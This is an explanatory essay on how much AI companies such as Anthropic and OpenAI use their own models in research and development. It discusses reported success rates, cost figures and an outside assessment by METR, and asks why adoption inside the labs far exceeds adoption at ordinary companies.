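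According to an Anthropic securities filing reported by Infobae in October 2026, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* aims to cover all of its research and development. Claude led about 26% of this work by August, up from under 1% in February. Here, "led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) adds that Claude at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely on its own.

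Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records and messages, sorted them into categories, and had Claude judge how much of the work in each category AI did. Since Claude rated its own contribution, the 26% is a rough estimate. The increase since February is probably real, because only a very large change in how Claude rated the work could otherwise explain it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finish research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a rise from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, in which an agent watches for problems while a new model is trained, but 25% for writing the code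 that runs finished models for users.

The difference between 79% and 25% is more likely to come from agents being worse at one kind of work than from poor organisation, since the same company set up both kinds and wants both to succeed. Code that serves millions of users has to be fast as well as correct, and a small change can affect many other parts of the system. These failures are therefore good evidence for Patel's view. Even with willing colleagues and excellent access, agents failed to finish more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks by themselves.

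However, Anthropic uses Claude in over 90% of its research and development, while most office workers who use AI use it very little. Anyone can buy models nearly as good as those the AI companies use, so the models' ability alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Ordinary companies have worse data, slower approval and employees who know less about AI.

There are several other possible explanations, however:

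- *The work is different.* AI research involves a lot of programming, which suits agents unusually well. An accounts department might use AI less even if it were equally well organised.
- *The models may be better.* AI companies use some models before they release them, so their employees may be several months ahead of everyone else.
- *AI is cheaper for them.* OpenAI's median researcher used AI worth $2,400 a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the highest use at $23,000 a day. OpenAI pays only what it costs to run the models, and few companies would spend even that on a clerk.
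- *Employees choose what to delegate.* If researchers mostly give agents tasks that suit them, the success rate will be higher than it would be for all their work. It could also fall as better agents encourage people to delegate harder tasks.

The companies also choose which figures to publish. The best outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with research. But Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR also said that much of it had several plausible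 interpretations.

Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, yet its models were improving only about twice as fast. Doubling the pace of progress is already a large effect. The two figures also measure different things, and much of the extra code may be of little value. Even so, the gap suggests that something other than writing code limits progress at a company that uses AI almost everywhere. Researchers still need computing power for their experiments and have to wait for the results. *AGI is not a milestone* predicted limits of this kind.

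A fairer comparison would look at the same job in both kinds of company. Anthropic and OpenAI have suppliers to pay, so their accounts departments could report how much of that work their agents finish unaided. An ordinary company could give the same model the same job. If the agents finished far more at the AI companies, the most likely reason would be better data and permissions. If they finished no more there, despite those companies' eagerness to use them, the model's own limitations would probably be the reason.
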